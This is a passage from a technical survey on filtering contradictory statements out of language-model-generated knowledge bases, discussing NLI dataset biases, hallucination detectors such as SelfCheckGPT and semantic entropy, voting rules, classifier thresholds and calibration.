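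A model trained on these labels learns the assumption along with the task. All five annotators chose "contradiction" for "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road", although both statements could be true at once. Some later annotation projects made the rule explicit. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) instructed workers to answer "No", the same answer as for a contradiction, if the texts seemed to describe "two completely separate events".

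*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduces MultiNLI, which extends the task to fiction, letters, conversations and government documents and has about 393,000 training pairs. Its creators expected more disagreement about whether two sentences described the same event, but after some trial and error their annotators agreed almost as often as SNLI's. This shows that the annotators shared a convention, but it may be the wrong one for a knowledge base. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces some of the remaining disagreements to pairs that don't make clear whether two phrases refer to the same person or when a statement should hold.

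Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the assumption in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. They paired factual claims with Wikipedia sentences, most of which were about something else, and kept 1,143 pairs that an existing NLI model had labelled as entailment or contradiction. When they read these pairs themselves, they judged only 66 to be contradictions. They then trained other models on different datasets and tested them on the same pairs. A model trained on SNLI found 94% of the contradictions, but only 8.4% of the pairs it flagged as contradictions were correct, a precision barely above the 5.8% that flagging every pair would have given. A model trained on MultiNLI found the same share of the contradictions with a precision of 10.9%.

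These precision figures are lower than a filter would normally achieve, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs that had already misled one classifier. They also tried removing training examples with little word overlap, which were more likely to depend on the shared-scene assumption. For a model trained on five datasets, this raised precision from 15.8% to 20.3% but lowered recall from 92.4% to 84.8%.

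The assumption does little harm in a collection like NeuroComparatives, where every statement about "planes" refers to planes in general. It is riskier for statements about particular events. A politician can win an election in one year and lose one in another, and a classifier may treat the two results as contradictory accounts of the same election.

About a third of the pairs in SNLI are also contradictions, because its creators required equal numbers of all three labels. In an older series of inference datasets, the share is about 10%, according to the Stanford NLP Group's page for its *Stanford Contradiction Corpora*. A model trained on SNLI may therefore flag too many pairs when contradictions are rare.

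### Hard pairs from generated knowledge

#### Words of frequency

"Train tickets are typically cheaper than airline tickets" and "train tickets can be more expensive than airline tickets" are both true. "Typically" allows exceptions, and "can" means only that some exist, so the correct label is neutral. But the sentences differ mainly in their opposite adjectives, as easy contradictions do. Training data built from photo captions probably contains few such cases, because a caption describes a single scene.

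Small changes to the pair make a useful test of a classifier. "Typically cheaper" does contradict "typically more expensive", and "always cheaper" contradicts "can be more expensive". If the classifier gives both of these pairs scores similar to the original pair's, it is relying on the adjectives and largely ignoring the words that qualify them.

#### Different properties

A classifier can mistake two statements about different things for a contradiction. An electric car can be more expensive to buy than a petrol car but cheaper to run, because the opposite adjectives describe different costs. De Marneffe and colleagues' system wrongly judged a report that Nike's profit had grown 32% to contradict another that its US orders had grown 12%. In their development data, pairs with matching verbs and subjects but different objects (or the reverse) were contradictory only 55% of the time. Many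 relations allow several objects. Kenya can have several diplomatic partners, for example, but the Channel Tunnel connects only two places.

#### Numbers and dates

Two figures for a city's population may differ because of rounding or because they describe different years. In the Wikipedia study, the best-performing system wrongly flagged both kinds of difference as inconsistencies. But a classifier cannot ignore all small differences, since nearly a quarter of the real inconsistencies in that study were between numbers that differed by one. Including the year in each generated statement would help separate outdated figures from wrong ones.

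#### Shared names

All the systems in the Wikipedia study often confused different things that share a name. If a model generates correct birth dates for two people called John Smith, a filter that treats them as one person will find a contradiction between two true statements. Adding a short description to each name, such as an occupation, could help the classifier tell them apart.

#### Missing context

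"Cassie hates coffee" and "she buys coffee every day" seem to conflict until one learns that Cassie buys it for her colleagues. The example comes from *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026), which studied 275 MultiNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. "Contradiction" was the most common label for every pair but was never unanimous, and its average share was 62%. The researchers then asked language models to write explanations that would make such pairs compatible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about 62% of the 195 pairs that another language model had judged contradictory. An invented explanation may be far-fetched, but the result suggests that many disputed contradictions depend on details that the sentences leave out, and generated statements also leave out a lot of detail.

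### Shortcuts that earlier models learned

A classifier can score well on SNLI or MultiNLI without comparing the two sentences. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018) notes that a simple classifier could predict SNLI's labels with high accuracy from the hypothesis alone. One likely reason is that people who have to write many false captions reuse stock ideas, such as a man sleeping. A filter that relied on this shortcut would flag some statements as contradicting almost every other candidate, regardless of topic.

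Other models relied too much on shared words. The HANS test, which *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) still uses, has 30,000 examples that test whether a model treats word overlap as a sign of entailment. A model that does so will miss the conflict between "Santer succeeded Delors" and "Delors succeeded Santer". *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) showed that nearly every pair could be shuffled into a word order that NLI models still labeled correctly. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) found that models struggled with a pair of antonyms when the training data had the two words in the opposite order.

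There is some evidence that large language models avoid the first of these shortcuts. *Math Natural Language Inference* replaced every premise with the same unrelated mathematical fact, and the four language models it tested correctly labelled essentially all the hypotheses as neutral. This was a small test on mathematical sentences, and it does not rule out other shortcuts.

### Small classifiers and large language models as judges

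A large language model can do the same job if a prompt asks whether two statements conflict, but the wording matters. One version of SelfCheckGPT asks a model whether a passage supports a sentence, and counts "no" as a sign of hallucination. In a pool of separate statements, that question would have the same flaw as the two-way score, because unrelated statements do not support each other. The prompt in *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) is better suited to a filter because it asks the model to consider whether both sentences could be true in the same context and whether they concern different aspects of one topic.

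LegalWiz compares a small NLI model (BART, trained on MultiNLI) with OpenAI's GPT-4o on synthetic legal documents. A hybrid combines their verdicts and uses the more confident one when they disagree. The table gives precision and recall on contradictory pairs.

| Detector | Precision, same document | Recall, same document | Precision, two documents | Recall, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 37% | 82% | 16% | 67% |
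| GPT-4o | 74% | 76% | 32% | 88% |
| Hybrid | 90% | 90% | 66% | 77% |

The published rates imply that 38 of the 100 same-document pairs (38%) and 51 of the 306 two-document pairs (17%) were real contradictions, so BART's precision was no better than flagging pairs at random. But the test set was biased against BART, because Mantravadi and colleagues built it from the pairs that the three detectors had flagged, plus the contradictions the researchers had planted. It included all of BART's false alarms but left out most of the pairs that BART had correctly not flagged. GPT-4o's advantage could be smaller on pairs that weren't selected this way.

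Legal language is also far from BART's training data. In *Privacy Washing*, a study of contradictions in privacy policies, Brackin (2026) reports that NLI models score above 90% on general benchmarks, but that DeBERTa-large, another small model, scored only 66% on a test of statute law. The everyday sentences in NeuroComparatives are closer to those in the general benchmarks.

On ordinary text, large models have less room to improve on the small ones. Chan and colleagues tested 13 language models, but no small NLI classifier, on MultiNLI pairs for which at least 80% of annotators had chosen the same label. Accuracy ranged from 59% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen model in the test, to 94% for Gemma-4-31B, with the three GPT-5.6 models between 92% and 93%. A language model's size clearly matters, so replacing a trained classifier with a very small chatbot could make a filter worse.

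Large models have a clearer advantage on pairs with mismatched contexts. On Chen and colleagues' difficult set, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had a precision of 37%, compared with 8% for the model trained only on SNLI and 11% for the one trained only on MultiNLI. But it found only 59% of the contradictions, while the other two found 94%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is several generations old, so current models may do better on both measures.

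#### What the judgements cost

Small classifiers remain in use partly because they need little computation. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) uses a version of DeBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI for all its NLI scores. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by the number of calls they make to each kind of model. A contradiction check takes one call with either a small classifier or a large language model, but the call to the large language model takes far more computation.

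The difference becomes large when the filter compares every pair of statements. If each comparison used 150 tokens, NeuroComparatives' 610 million comparisons would use about 92 billion tokens and cost about $92,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Putting all 27 candidates for an entity pair into one prompt would take perhaps 500 tokens, or about $870 for the whole collection, plus the cost of the model's answers.

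Some evidence suggests that batching need not reduce accuracy. In the Wikipedia study, one system had GPT-4o compare a fact with 20 retrieved passages one at a time, and another gave the model all the passages at once. Their AUROCs on the test set were 0.72 and 0.73. However, finding every conflict among 27 statements is harder than checking one fact against 20 passages.

Another way to save money is to screen the pairs with a cheap model and check only some of them with a large one. Mantravadi and colleagues send the large model every pair that BART labels contradictory or classifies with 70% confidence or less. The large model therefore rechecks uncertain "neutral" labels, but not contradictions that BART misses with higher confidence.

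Brackin's results show how much a screen can miss. His system compared only statements with similar wording or meaning, screened them with an NLI model, and then took a majority vote among three large language models acting as judges. When he dropped the similarity requirement for pairs going to the judges, the share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. He did not check the judges' verdicts against those of human experts, so some of the additional contradictions may be false alarms.

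## From pairwise judgements to a decision to keep or discard

A contradiction classifier scores pairs of statements, but a filter has to keep or discard each statement individually. The filter therefore needs a rule for combining all the scores that involve a statement into one decision.

### The rule in NeuroComparatives

Howard and colleagues discard statements that "contradict others more often than not". They give no formula for this rule, and the phrase has two plausible readings.

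On the literal reading, the filter discards a statement if it contradicts more than half of the other candidates for the same entity pair. In an average pool of 27 statements, that means at least 14 of the other 26. The filter removed about 12 statements from such a pool. For each of those 12 to have 14 contradictions, at least 102 of the pool's 351 pairs (29%) would have to be contradictory, even if all 12 contradicted one another. So many contradictions are hard to believe, because the comparisons deal with separate properties such as price, weight and noise, and a pair counted only if the classifier gave contradiction a probability of at least 0.99.

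The other reading weighs contradictions against entailments. It would explain why Howard and colleagues also set a threshold for entailment, at 0.85, which would have little purpose if only contradictions mattered. For a statement *i*, let

- con(*i*) be the number of other candidates that contradict *i* with a probability of at least 0.99
- ent(*i*) be the number of other candidates that entail *i* with a probability of at least 0.85

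The filter discards *i* if con(*i*) > ent(*i*), and neutral pairs have no effect. Under this rule, a single contradiction removes a statement that no other candidate supports, so six contradictory pairs could account for all 12 removals. This entailment reading is a reconstruction, but it fits the reported numbers much better than the literal reading.

### A worked example

One of GPT-2 XL's statements about cars and motorcycles was that motorcycles "generally have lower fuel consumption", and all three raters accepted it. Suppose the pool contains that statement and four others. Compared to cars, motorcycles

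- A: use less fuel
- B: have lower fuel consumption
- C: are more fuel-efficient
- D: use more fuel
- E: have fewer wheels

The table applies the entailment reading, assuming that the classifier makes no mistakes and treats A, B and C as paraphrases.

| Statement | Conflicts with | Support from | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | B, C | Keep |
| B | D | A, C | Keep |
| C | D | A, B | Keep |
| D | A, B, C | none | Discard |
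| E | none | none | Keep |

The filter gets the fuel question right. It also keeps E, which is true, but it has not tested E because no other candidate mentions wheels. If E had been "Motorcycles have more wheels", the filter would have kept it too.

The literal reading produces the same decisions here, since D contradicts three of the four other statements. If the pool also held four statements about noise, price and parking, D would contradict only three of the eight others and would be kept. Under the entailment reading, the extra statements would not change the decisions.

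### How the rule loses true statements

The rule favours the majority view among the generated statements, even when that view is false. Suppose GPT-2 XL had written that motorcycles "use more fuel", "have higher fuel consumption" and "are less fuel-efficient", and had written only once that they "use less fuel". The last statement, which is true, would have three contradictions and no entailments, so the filter would discard it. Each false statement would have one contradiction and two entailments, so the filter would keep all three.

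Deduplication guards against this but can also remove a correct majority. If it merges A, B and C into A, the pool shrinks to A, D and E. A and D then have one contradiction each and no support, so the filter discards both, including the true one. Under the literal reading, the filter would keep both, because each contradicts exactly half of the other two statements. In NeuroComparatives, deduplication came first and removed about five of every six candidates. Few paraphrases would have remained to support one another, so the filter may have discarded almost every statement it found to contradict another.

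A pipeline could preserve the majority by recording how many statements it merged. If A counted as three statements, D would contradict three statements, while A would contradict one and be supported by its two merged paraphrases. These weights would be more informative with random samples than with beam search.

Discarding both sides of an isolated contradiction is the better policy when a subject has plenty of other candidate statements. At the rate that Mündler and colleagues found for ChatGPT, 100 contradictory pairs would include 63 with two false statements and 37 with one. A filter that kept one statement from each pair at random would keep about 81 false statements and 19 true ones. Even a filter that always chose the true statement when there was one would keep 63 false statements and 37 true ones. That rate comes from a 2023 model writing encyclopaedic text, though, and the case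 for discarding both would be weaker for a model whose contradictions more often include one correct statement.

### Averaging the scores

A filter can also skip the yes-or-no verdicts and average the classifier's probabilities. SelfCheckGPT did this in 2023. Manakul and colleagues generated the passage to be checked at temperature 0 and another 20 passages at temperature 1. The score of sentence *i* is

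S(*i*) = (1/*N*) × Σ P(contradict | sentence *i*, passage *n*),

where *N* is 20 and the probability is the two-way score that leaves out the neutral class. A score near 1 means that nearly all the passages conflict with the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues measured the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. In their GPT-3 biographies, 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, so random scores would give an area of 73 out of 100. GPT-3's own token probabilities gave 83.2. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5 for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT on the same data.

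Averaging works less well on a pool of single statements because unrelated statements dilute the average. Suppose the classifier gives opposites a contradiction probability of 0.95 and every other pair 0.02. Among the five motorcycle statements, D averages 0.72 and A averages 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.5 separates them. With ten more statements about other properties, D's average falls to 0.22 and A's to 0.09, and the same cutoff keeps both. SelfCheckGPT largely avoids this dilution because a whole passage about the same person is likely to cover the same point.

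Elaraby, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *HALO*, take a broader average. They sample five responses to a question, score each of the ten pairs from −1 (total contradiction) to 1 (complete agreement), and take the mean. They use this mean to decide when BLOOM 7B, a small open model, needs an answer from GPT-4. In a knowledge base, such a score could identify subjects on which the model is unreliable, but not which statement to discard.

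### Asking about the same point again

In a pool of miscellaneous statements, some claims are tested many times and others never. Two older methods deal with this by making the model address the same point more than once.

#### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to one question and group those that entail each other in both directions. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. In its simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, this is

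H = −Σ *p*(*c*) × log *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30 (using natural logarithms). If six answers named KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and four named KRAS G12D, the entropy would be 0.67.

Each question gets a single score, so a system that uses it to refuse uncertain questions would lose the six correct answers along with the four wrong ones. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

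Requiring entailment in both directions is stricter than requiring no contradiction. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. A contradiction filter would have found no conflict.

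Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to biographies, where a new sample may cover a different part of the person's life. They took 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The same step would give statement E a real test by asking whether motorcycles have more or fewer wheels than cars.

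#### Triggering a second statement

Mündler and colleagues (2023) also generate a new statement for comparison, but they use it to edit the text. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. The procedure had three steps:

1. Trigger: a small program extracted the subject and relation ("He", "was born"), and ChatGPT wrote a new sentence to complete them. The result was "He was born in 1960."
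2. Detect: ChatGPT, now acting as a judge, explained whether the two sentences conflicted and then answered yes or no.
3. Revise: ChatGPT removed the disputed information, leaving "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. A filter that discarded the whole sentence would also have lost his country of birth.

The method triggered contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's. When ChatGPT judged its own sentence pairs, its precision was 84.2% and its recall was 83.2%. Revision removed 89.5% of the contradictions without reducing the number of informative sentences, which Mündler and colleagues defined as those that did not lead to a contradiction.

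The choice of judge had a large effect. Llama 2 70B had 95.3% precision on the same pairs but found only 45.8% of the contradictions, and the smaller Vicuna-13B found 25.1%. These are all 2023 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the original text was sampled at temperature 1 and the second sentence at temperature 0, so the test roughly compares a random draw with the model's most probable answer. If that answer is false, the test misses the error when the original sentence also contains it, and flags the original sentence when it is true. When the two sentences contradict each other, removing the disputed detail is safer than trusting either one.

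Each statement needs only a few tests, so the total number of tests grows in proportion to the number of statements rather than its square. But every test requires new text and a judgement from a large model. Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the original description, partly because each prompt repeated the text before the sentence being tested.

### Comparing triples

Freeman's sentence combined a date with a country, and most of the rules above would have given it one score. FactSelfCheck scores each fact separately. Sawczyn and colleagues had a language model list the entities and relations in a passage and then write the passage's facts as triples. The model then extracted triples from the sampled passages using the same entities and relations, so that a fact would tend to take the same form in every passage where it appeared.

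The simplest version of the method counts exact matches. The score of fact *f* is

H(*f*) = 1 − (number of samples that contain *f*) / (number of samples),

so a fact in 15 of 20 samples scores 0.25. Two other versions ask a language model whether each sample supports the fact, using either the sample's triples or its text, and average the answers. A sentence can then take the score of its worst fact.

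On the GPT-3 biographies, this approach found false sentences about as well as SelfCheckGPT, but no better:

| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, asking a language model | 93.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI classifier | 92.5 |
| FactSelfCheck, asking about the sample's text | 92.5 |
| FactSelfCheck, asking about the sample's triples | 91.8 |
| FactSelfCheck, exact matches | 88.5 |

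Exact matching probably did worst because it misses facts that are worded differently. For every method that Sawczyn and colleagues tested with different numbers of samples, accuracy rose steeply up to about five samples and slowly after that.

Flagging suspect triples helped more than flagging whole sentences when a language model tried to correct the passages from its own knowledge. When the model wasn't told what was wrong, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised the share to 25% (a relative gain of 10.6%), and a list of suspect triples raised it to 31% (a relative gain of 35.5%). Most sentences were still false after correction, so for a knowledge base it would be safer to delete a suspect triple than to ask the same model to repair it.

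### Detectors under one protocol

The results above come from different models, datasets and measures. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, and every method that needed samples used the same five. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as correct or hallucinated. The table shows average AUROCs for question answering, the task closest to stating facts, on the four models that went through the full evaluation.

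| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI classifier | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Shared wording among samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

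Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, and SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations with labelled examples. On all four models, SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score performed better than semantic entropy but worse than perplexity, even though perplexity needs no extra samples.

The contradiction score also depended heavily on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.81 on mathematical word problems but only 0.53 on problems that require scientific theorems and 0.55 on code. Li and colleagues found that no family of detectors was best in every setting.

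Semantic entropy scored much lower here than the 0.790 it scored in Farquhar and colleagues' study. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenHalDet used half as many samples, newer models and a wider mix of questions, including multiple choice. A detector's published score therefore poorly predicts how it will do in another pipeline.

Perplexity's results on OpenHalDet are a reason to test the contradiction filter against simply discarding the statements with the worst NeuroLogic scores, which are also based on token probabilities. However, OpenHalDet tests answers to set questions, not pools of generated statements, and AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers rather than the effect of a particular discard rule.

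### Surviving contradiction and being repeated

These methods mix two tests. One asks whether any other output contradicts a statement, and the other asks whether any other output repeats it. The motorcycle statements show how the results can differ:

| | Another candidate repeats it | No other candidate repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate contradicts it | (none in this pool) | E: fewer wheels |
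| Some candidate contradicts it | A, B, C: less fuel | D: more fuel |

Under the entailment reading of the NeuroComparatives rule, a statement needs to be repeated only if another candidate contradicts it. No candidate contradicts E, so the rule keeps it. FactSelfCheck's exact-match score counts a fact's absence from the other samples as evidence against it, so E would get the worst possible score, the same as D.

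For a question with one answer, such as a birth date, the tests give nearly the same results, because a sample that doesn't repeat the date usually gives a different one. Their results diverge when a question has many true answers. If ten samples each named a different diplomatic partner of Kenya, none would contradict another, but none would repeat another either, and semantic entropy would be at its maximum.

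#### What repeated runs have in common

A repetition test is only useful if the model tends to state the same facts each time. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) checked this in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* by repeatedly building small knowledge bases. They used the recursive method behind GPTKB, in which a model writes triples about a starting subject, and the named entities in those triples become the next subjects. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times at temperature 0 on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40.

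The runs were similar in size, but their contents differed. Giordano and Razniewski measured overlap by dividing the number of entity names that two runs shared by the number of distinct names across both. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the stock index. Two runs of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share half their names. Matching names by the similarity of their embeddings raised agreement to between 58% and 69%, depending on the topic. Raising the temperature to 1 in the Babylon runs made almost no difference.

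Many of the gaps had little to do with the model's knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that appeared in one Babylon run but not in another. Ten were missing because the second run never reached the entity that led to them, and three because it did not produce the necessary relation. Five were present under slightly different names, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", and the second run classified the other two as plain text. Whole subjects could disappear this way. Two of the ten runs produced the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight produced none.

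A fact's absence from a run is therefore weak evidence that the fact is false. Asking every run about the same subjects would make the repetition test fairer, because each run would have the chance to state the fact.

#### Keeping what several runs agree on

Giordano and Razniewski also combined runs to get more stable results. They kept only the entities that appeared in all of runs 1 to 3, did the same for runs 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and compared the three sets. Embedding-based agreement rose from 58.3% for single runs to 75%. For the knowledge bases they released, they used a looser rule and kept every triple found in at least three of the ten runs. The table shows how many triples would remain under different requirements.

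| Minimum number of runs | Babylon | *The Big Bang Theory* | DAX 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,320 | 4,631 | 5,999 |
| 2 | 20,859 | 1,925 | 2,976 |
| 3 | 12,738 | 1,295 | 2,056 |
| 5 | 6,532 | 754 | 1,139 |
| 10 | 1,160 | 171 | 302 |

About 61% of the Babylon triples appeared in only one run. The three-run rule kept 24% of all the triples, slightly more than the 11,671 that an average single run produced. These counts require exact matches, so a fact that the model worded differently each time could fail the rule even if every run stated it.

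The study uses three runs because the curve of surviving triples bends most sharply there. The bend depends only on how often triples recur. The study did not measure accuracy, so it shows that combining runs makes a knowledge base more reproducible, but not more accurate.

Material on well-known subjects is also repeated more often. Among the Babylon entities, overlap between runs was 0.22 for those without a Wikidata entry and 0.51 for the quarter with the most Wikidata statements. A strict rule would therefore remove a larger share of the material on obscure subjects, which may be what a generated knowledge base was meant to add.

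A filter could instead use the number of runs containing each triple to break ties between conflicting triples. If one birth date appeared in seven runs and a conflicting date in two, the filter could discard the rarer date while keeping uncontested triples that appeared only once. Deduplicating a single pool removes the repeated triples needed for a majority vote, but separate runs would supply them if the pipeline counted how many runs contained each triple before merging.

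## How the classifier threshold trades recall for precision

A contradiction filter needs a threshold to turn the classifier's probability for each pair into a decision. Howard and colleagues counted a contradiction only at a probability of 0.99 or more, and an entailment only at 0.85 or more. They said this was to make the classifier more precise, so that the pairs it flagged would usually be flagged correctly.

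Under the entailment reading of the rule, the filter discards a statement if more candidates contradict it than entail it. Raising the contradiction threshold removes votes against statements, so the filter discards fewer of them, while raising the entailment threshold removes votes in their favour, so it discards more.

Suppose one candidate contradicts "motorcycles use less fuel than cars" with a probability of 0.995, and another entails it with a probability of 0.80. At the thresholds in NeuroComparatives, the statement has one vote against it and none for it, so the filter discards it. Lowering the entailment threshold to 0.75 would tie the vote, and the filter would keep the statement. Raising the contradiction threshold to 0.999 would also keep it. Under the literal reading of the rule, which counts only contradictions, the entailment threshold would have no effect.

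### Why false alarms dominate when contradictions are rare

An average pool of 27 statements contains 351 pairs. Suppose 20 are truly contradictory and 331 are not. The table uses invented rates to show how the classifier might label these pairs at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 20 contradictions found | 90% | 50% |
| Share of the other 331 pairs wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.3% |
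| Correct flags | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 17 | about 1 |
| Precision on pairs | 52% | 91% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to 331 pairs, while the 90% recall applies to only 20. The classifier therefore produces almost as many false alarms as correct flags. In general, if *p* is the share of pairs that are contradictory, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

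precision = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Precision therefore depends on the share of contradictory pairs in the pool as well as on the classifier. If a third of the pairs were contradictory, as in SNLI, the same classifier would have a precision of 90% at a threshold of 0.5. If only two of the 351 pairs were contradictory, its precision would be 9% at 0.5 and only 49% at 0.99.

False alarms are especially harmful under the entailment reading, because one flag can remove both statements in a pair if no other candidate supports them. One false alarm would affect only two statements, while 17 scattered at random over the pool would affect about 20 of the 27. Deduplication had already removed most of the paraphrases that could have supported those statements, so a threshold of 0.5 could have emptied many pools.

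### Precision on pairs and precision of the knowledge base

A higher threshold makes contradiction flags more reliable, but it does not necessarily make the knowledge base more accurate, because the filter tends to keep more false statements as well as more true ones.

A hypothetical knowledge base has 1,000 statements, 300 of them false, and 100 contradictory pairs that share no statements. Both statements are false in about 63% of these pairs, as in Mündler and colleagues' ChatGPT data, and only one is false in the rest. The filter discards both statements in every flagged pair. False alarms fall at random on the 800 statements that contradict nothing, and no statement is in two flagged pairs. The recall and precision on pairs come from the invented example above.

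| | No filter | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 83 | 5 |
| Precision on pairs | n/a | 52% | 91% |
| False statements discarded | 0 | 175 | 83 |
| True statements discarded | 0 | 171 | 27 |
| Statements left | 1,000 | 654 | 890 |
| Share of remaining statements that are true | 70% | 81% | 76% |

The higher threshold nearly doubles the classifier's precision on pairs but leaves the knowledge base less accurate. At the lower threshold, the classifier finds 40 more real contradictions, and most of the statements in those pairs are false. The extra false alarms do much less damage to accuracy because they discard true and false statements roughly in proportion to how often each occurs. Their main drawback is lost content, since the lower threshold keeps 529 true statements and the higher one keeps 673.

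This result depends on which statements the false alarms affect. If they affected only true statements, the lower threshold would leave a knowledge base that was 77% true, and the higher threshold one that was 75% true. With many more such false alarms, the higher threshold would leave the larger share of true statements. Pairs such as "typically cheaper" and "can be more expensive" could plausibly cause such false alarms.

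NeuroComparatives needed only five statements per entity pair, so a somewhat lower threshold might have raised its acceptance rate further, as long as enough pools still had five statements.

#### When the voting rule changes the effect

A higher threshold may leave the outcome unchanged if several candidates contradict the same statement. In the earlier pool of motorcycle statements, three candidates contradicted the false statement that motorcycles use more fuel. If the classifier missed two of those conflicts at a higher threshold, the false statement would still have one vote against it and none in its favour, so the filter would discard it.

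A classifier that misses contradictions can even improve the knowledge base when the majority is wrong. In the reversed example, where three false statements outvoted a true one, a threshold high enough to miss all three conflicts would keep all four statements, including the true one.

The literal reading changes the calculation much more, because it requires at least 14 contradictions to discard a statement from an average pool. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a statement would receive only one or two false flags on average, so even a threshold of 0.5 would rarely remove a statement by mistake. At a threshold of 0.99, the filter would remove almost nothing. If recall were 50%, a statement that contradicted 20 others would receive about ten flags and stay. The filter in NeuroComparatives removed nearly half of the statements at 0.99, which is another reason to prefer the entailment reading.

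### What a score of 0.99 means

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 99% of the pairs to which a calibrated classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.99 are contradictions. The softmax formula does not ensure this, because it gives 0.99 whenever the exponential of the contradiction score is 99 times the sum of the other two exponentials, regardless of how often pairs with such scores are contradictions. Valentin and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident.

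Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, the model family that NeuroComparatives used for its contradiction classifier, on natural language inference and two other tasks. The models were well calibrated on text like their training data and less so on unfamiliar text, although their calibration error there was as much as 3.5 times lower than that of older models. GPT-2 XL's comparisons of sandals and nightshirts are unlike the photo captions and documents in the usual training sets, so good calibration on those sets may not carry over to them.

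If contradictions are rarer in the pool than in the classifier's test data, its scores will be too high, even if it was perfectly calibrated on that data. Suppose a third of the test pairs were contradictions, which is odds of 1 to 2. In the pool of 351 pairs, the odds are 20 to 331, about eight times lower. If contradictory and non-contradictory pairs each look the same in both sets, the odds of a contradiction at any given score are also about eight times lower. A score of 0.99 then means a 92% chance of a contradiction, and a score of 0.5 means an 11% chance. A pair would need a score of about 0.89 to be as likely contradictory as not.

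#### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence by dividing the classifier's three raw scores by a number *T* before applying softmax. Developers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled pairs. For raw scores of −2 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 5 for contradiction, the contradiction probability is 99.2% without scaling and 89.9% with *T* = 2.

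Desai and Durrett found that temperature scaling worked well on text like the training data. Training the models with label smoothing, which makes the target labels slightly less than certain, helped on unfamiliar text. Other methods use observed frequencies. Histogram binning, for instance, divides the scores into bands and replaces each score with the share of labelled pairs in its band that were contradictions.

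Valentin and colleagues measured the effect of calibration on an NLI classifier that scored a language model's answers to trivia questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. Calibration lowered the score from 0.367, worse than that constant guess, to 0.192 and raised accuracy from 51% to 75%.

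Part of the gain probably came from learning how common correct answers were. About 69% of the answers were correct, so a detector that accepted all of them would have been 69% accurate. Calibration barely changed the accuracy of SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score on the same questions, which was 80% before and after.

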